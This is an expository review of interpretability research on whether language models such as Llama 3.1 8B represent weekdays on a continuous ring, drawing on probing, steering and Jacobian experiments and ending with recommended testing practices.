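A circular probe can return any angle, even for a concept with only seven values. Suppose it returns 77° for a prompt about a weekday, halfway between Tuesday (51°) and Wednesday (103°). That angle could represent the midnight between the two days or uncertainty about which day it is, or it could have no meaning in the model. The evidence so far favours the last interpretation, though most of it comes from one model.

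### What a continuous circle would mean

Modell defines a representation of a concept as a map that gives each value of the concept its own vector. If the map is also continuous, a small change in the value causes only a small change in the vector, and under mild conditions the vectors form a curve or surface with the same topology as the concept. Any seven distinct vectors meet the continuity condition for the weekdays, because there are no small changes between seven separate values. A claim that the model represents weekdays on a continuous circle therefore implies that it also represents values in between, such as times of the week.

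Seven weekdays or twelve months can form a ring in a model's embeddings even if the points between them don't represent anything. For example, the co-occurrence statistics that Karkada and colleagues studied arrange the months in a circle without any variable for the time of year.

Gupta and colleagues ask for evidence that ordinary inputs produce vectors between the labels, and that those vectors affect the output as an intermediate value would. *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that locate concepts in a model, uses a weaker test. It samples points on a curve through the average vectors of a concept's values, puts them into the model and checks that the output contains only valid instances of the concept. A point halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday would pass even if the model treated it as Tuesday.

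### The case for continuity

Engels and colleagues observed that the weekdays in their plots cluster at the corners of a heptagon, with nothing between neighbouring days. They then gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday", and projected the layer-30 hidden states onto the top two principal components of the weekdays. The early phrases lay closer to the previous day and the late phrases closer to the next. "Morning" and "evening" had a similar effect. In the plane they found with a sparse autoencoder, "weekend" lay between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January.

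This evidence consists of plots, with no control phrases and no intervention on the shifts. The patching results cover angles between the days but include only the top answer at each point, so a gradual change in the probabilities would look the same as a sudden one.

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) measured the probabilities. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" and took the hidden states at the last token in layer 28 of 32. They averaged the states for questions with the same correct answer and drew a smooth closed curve, a periodic cubic spline, through the seven averages. Then they moved the hidden state from one day's average to another's in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line.

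On the curve from Monday to Thursday, the probability passed smoothly through Tuesday and Wednesday. On straight lines it jumped between days that are not neighbours. They also fitted a curve to the output probabilities themselves, using the Hellinger distance between two distributions p and q,

d(p, q) = ‖√p − √q‖/√2,

which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Distances along the two curves had a correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.89 when they measured the hidden states in straight lines.

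These results support the ring more than they support continuity. The curve takes its order from the angles of the averages in the top two principal components, so the calendar order is a real finding. But the curve goes exactly through every average, so any path along it from Monday to Thursday has to pass through Tuesday and Wednesday. The method itself also produces part of the high correlation. If the seven days had unrelated, equally distant vectors and the model answered equally confidently for each, both curves would consist of seven equal arcs and the correlation would be close to 1 for any order of the days.

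The smoothness may also have a simpler explanation. At the last token of layer 28, the hidden state is nearly an answer, and few layers remain to process it. Moving between the vectors for two answers would then blend their probabilities even if the model never produces the vectors in between. Wurgaft and colleagues chose a late layer to make sure that the model had finished computing the geometry. They also averaged each path over 16 prompts, which would blur any jumps that happen at different points in different prompts.

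### Steering at layer 2

Gupta and colleagues repeated the steering much earlier in the model, and the response changed in steps. Their test builds on *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024), in which Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues took hidden states from two prompts after the first layer and gradually changed one into the other. When the prompts were dissimilar, the output barely changed at first, then changed sharply, then barely changed again. The output changed at a nearly even rate for similar prompts, such as a sentence ending in either "a cloud of mist" or "a cloud of dust".

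Flat stretches, where small changes to a hidden state barely affect the output, may be a mark of states that the model actually produces. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) found in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* that artificial hidden states lack these flat surroundings. If the weekday ring is continuous, the output should therefore be about equally insensitive to small changes everywhere on it. If the ring only connects seven separate states, sensitivity should be low at the days and higher between them.

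The main prompts were 20 sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train", each with all seven days. Gupta and colleagues avoided questions about weekdays because these push the model towards naming a day, which could itself produce steps. Weekday names had 74% of the next-token probability after the questions and only 2% after the sentences. As in the earlier study, they drew a spline through the seven averages. At the weekday token in layer 2, they replaced the hidden state x by

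x′ = x + σ(u) − c,

where σ(u) is a point on the spline and c is the average for the day in the prompt. This moves the state round the ring and keeps whatever else distinguishes the prompt.

As the steered point moved at constant speed, the output and the layer-28 hidden state changed slowly near each weekday and quickly between weekdays. This difference in speed grew from layer to layer. Steering at layer 28 gave a smoother response.

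They also computed the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each coordinate of the layer-28 state changes with each coordinate of the layer-2 state. Its size, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, had seven minima, one at each weekday. The low regions extended outwards from the ring like spokes, which is where the paper's title comes from. The table shows sensitivity between the days divided by sensitivity at the days.

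| Direction of the change | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| Random direction outside the ring's space | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| Overall size of the Jacobian | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

The first row is strong evidence for steps in Llama and Mistral. The last row is a better measure of whether the points between days are unnatural for the model. The difference in that row is only 12% in Llama and nearly zero in GPT-2 XL.

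#### Why the layer matters

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, offer an explanation for the difference between early and late steering. In GPT-2 Large, the flat stretches became flatter and the jumps sharper with more layers between the change and the measurement. Holding the MLP outputs fixed removed this effect, while holding the attention outputs fixed barely changed it. Late steering leaves few MLPs after it to create steps.

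On the arithmetic questions from Wurgaft and colleagues, steering the weekday token worked about 70% of the time up to layer 14 and never from layer 22 onward. Steering the answer position had no effect until layer 18. The early ring therefore holds the day in the question, and the late ring holds the answer. Using the same prompts, Gupta and colleagues found that the response changed in steps when they steered the early ring and smoothly when they steered the late one.

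Steps could appear because the early layers store only seven states, or because later MLPs round a continuous value to the nearest day. To decide between these explanations, we need to know whether any input puts the hidden state between two days.

### Time of day lies off the ring

Gupta and colleagues tested the effect of the time of day using the "It was {time} on {day}." sentences in which PCA had revealed the ring. The first principal component of Llama's hidden states mostly followed the clock time, and 99.8% of the variation among the averages for different hours was outside the plane of the ring.

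The small remainder reproduced the pattern that Engels and colleagues saw, with early times shifted towards the previous day and late times towards the next. But the shift was at most 6.3°, and neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. If the ring worked like a clock, with noon at each day's position, 11 p.m. would be about 24° past that position. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

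An intervention then tested whether the model uses the shift. The prompts stopped just before a time, as in "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", and the researchers computed the average hour that the model predicted from the probabilities of 625 ways to write a clock time. They used 12 such sentences with all seven days, and compared three changes of equal length at the weekday token:

| Change to the hidden state | Effect on the predicted hour |
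|---|---|
| Along the ring, up to halfway to the next or previous day | less than 0.02 hours |
| In a random direction | less than 0.03 hours |
| Along the off-ring difference between late and early times | 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later |

The third row matters most because it shows that a change in the time of day can be detected with these prompts. The model represents the time at the weekday token, in a direction outside the ring. This is much better evidence than the original plots, although those came from Mistral 7B and this experiment used Llama.

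### Uncertainty changes the radius

A point between Monday and Tuesday might instead mean that the model is unsure which day is right. Gupta and colleagues wrote 6,720 prompts that favour one of two days to different degrees, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." The wording ranges from "always" and "never", through "usually" and "sometimes", to an even split. The researchers read the layer 28 hidden state at the final full stop.

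As the split became more even, the points moved towards the centre rather than round the ring. For pairs of days two apart, their average distance from the centre fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the ring's radius, while their typical angular distance from the nearest day hardly changed (0.19 and 0.22 of a day's step). When the prompt favoured the other day, most points appeared in that day's direction and moved outwards again. Five other ways of expressing uncertainty, including percentages and odds, gave the same pattern.

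Averaging over these prompts would be misleading. If half the points lie towards Monday and half towards Wednesday, their mean points to Tuesday, which none of the prompts mention. Gupta and colleagues therefore analysed the two groups separately. But the groups for neighbouring days were too close together to separate cleanly, so the evidence is weakest for the gaps between those days, which a continuous ring would have to fill.

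Wurgaft and colleagues report a compatible result for Llama 3.1 70B, where uncertainty also had its own dimension. They made weekday questions harder by adding up to 20 days. The averages for small and large additions formed separate rings, arranged roughly like a cylinder, and the model's answers were less certain on the rings for larger additions.

### Natural text shifts all seven days together

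Ordinary text might produce points between the weekdays in ways that the artificial prompts so far did not test. Gupta and colleagues took 49,678 excerpts, each 16 tokens long and ending in a weekday, from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. They used about a third of the excerpts to find the plane of the ring and projected the layer-28 states of the rest onto it.

At first the gaps between weekdays looked well filled. Points for the same weekday typically lay 0.65 ring radii from their average, and neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart. To find out why, the researchers replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other six days and subtracted the average of the seven resulting vectors. The scatter fell to 0.23 radii, and seven distinct clusters appeared.

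A shift that the context applies to all the days alike therefore accounted for about seven-eighths of the scatter, measured in squared distance. The remaining scatter showed no sign of a systematic rotation around the ring. If it is equally large in all directions within the plane, it changes a day's angle by about 9° on average, well below the roughly 26° between a day and the midpoint to its neighbour.

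The excerpts all end in one of the seven day names, so they give limited evidence about points between the days. Words such as "weekend" are more likely to produce a state between two labels. The plot by Engels and colleagues is suggestive, but nobody has yet shown that the position of "weekend" affects the output, or that it is more than a mixture of Saturday and Sunday.

### How far the result extends

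Gupta and colleagues do not dispute that the weekdays form a ring, but they claim that the stretches between the days have no meaning of their own. They also state several limits.

Weekday names among the possible outputs amplify the steps but don't fully explain them. Excluding the 14 weekday tokens from the output made the response much weaker, but its seven peaks remained. Random sets of 14 tokens showed the same pattern, and the tokens with the strongest sevenfold pattern were unrelated to weekdays.

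The high sensitivity between days could also be specific to the spline, since a different curve through the same seven averages would pass through different points between them. Low sensitivity may not reliably identify natural hidden states either. Janiak and colleagues found that the contrast between similar and dissimilar prompts was smaller in larger Qwen2 models, which is a reason to calibrate the test first on a concept known to be continuous.

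Weekdays are also especially likely to be represented as separate states, because there are only seven of them. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) steered a model between the average vectors for different colours, and likewise for temperatures, and its colour names and temperature descriptions changed smoothly. Gupta and colleagues leave such concepts to future work. Running their sensitivity test on colours would show whether the test can recognise a continuous representation.

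### Testing for continuity

Anyone who wants to interpret the angles between labels can adopt four practices from these experiments.

- **Report the radius with the angle.** In the uncertainty prompts, the angle stayed near one of the two days while the radius fell by about a quarter. Plot individual points as well as averages.
- **Subtract the context mean.** Run each context with every label and subtract the average of those vectors. Without this step, a sideways shift of 0.65 radii turns the angle by 33°, enough for a probe to read the neighbouring day. In a test on a held-out day, the mean still has to exclude that day.
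- **Use neutral modifiers as controls.** Compare "very late on Monday" with phrases of the same length that have nothing to do with time, such as "very rainy". A shift is evidence about time only if it is larger than theirs or differs consistently in direction.
- **Steer early as well as late.** Choose an early layer where moving the label still changes the answer, and take small steps between neighbouring labels. Look at single prompts before averaging. To test a particular meaning, such as the time of day, measure an output that depends on it, and include a direction known to change that output.
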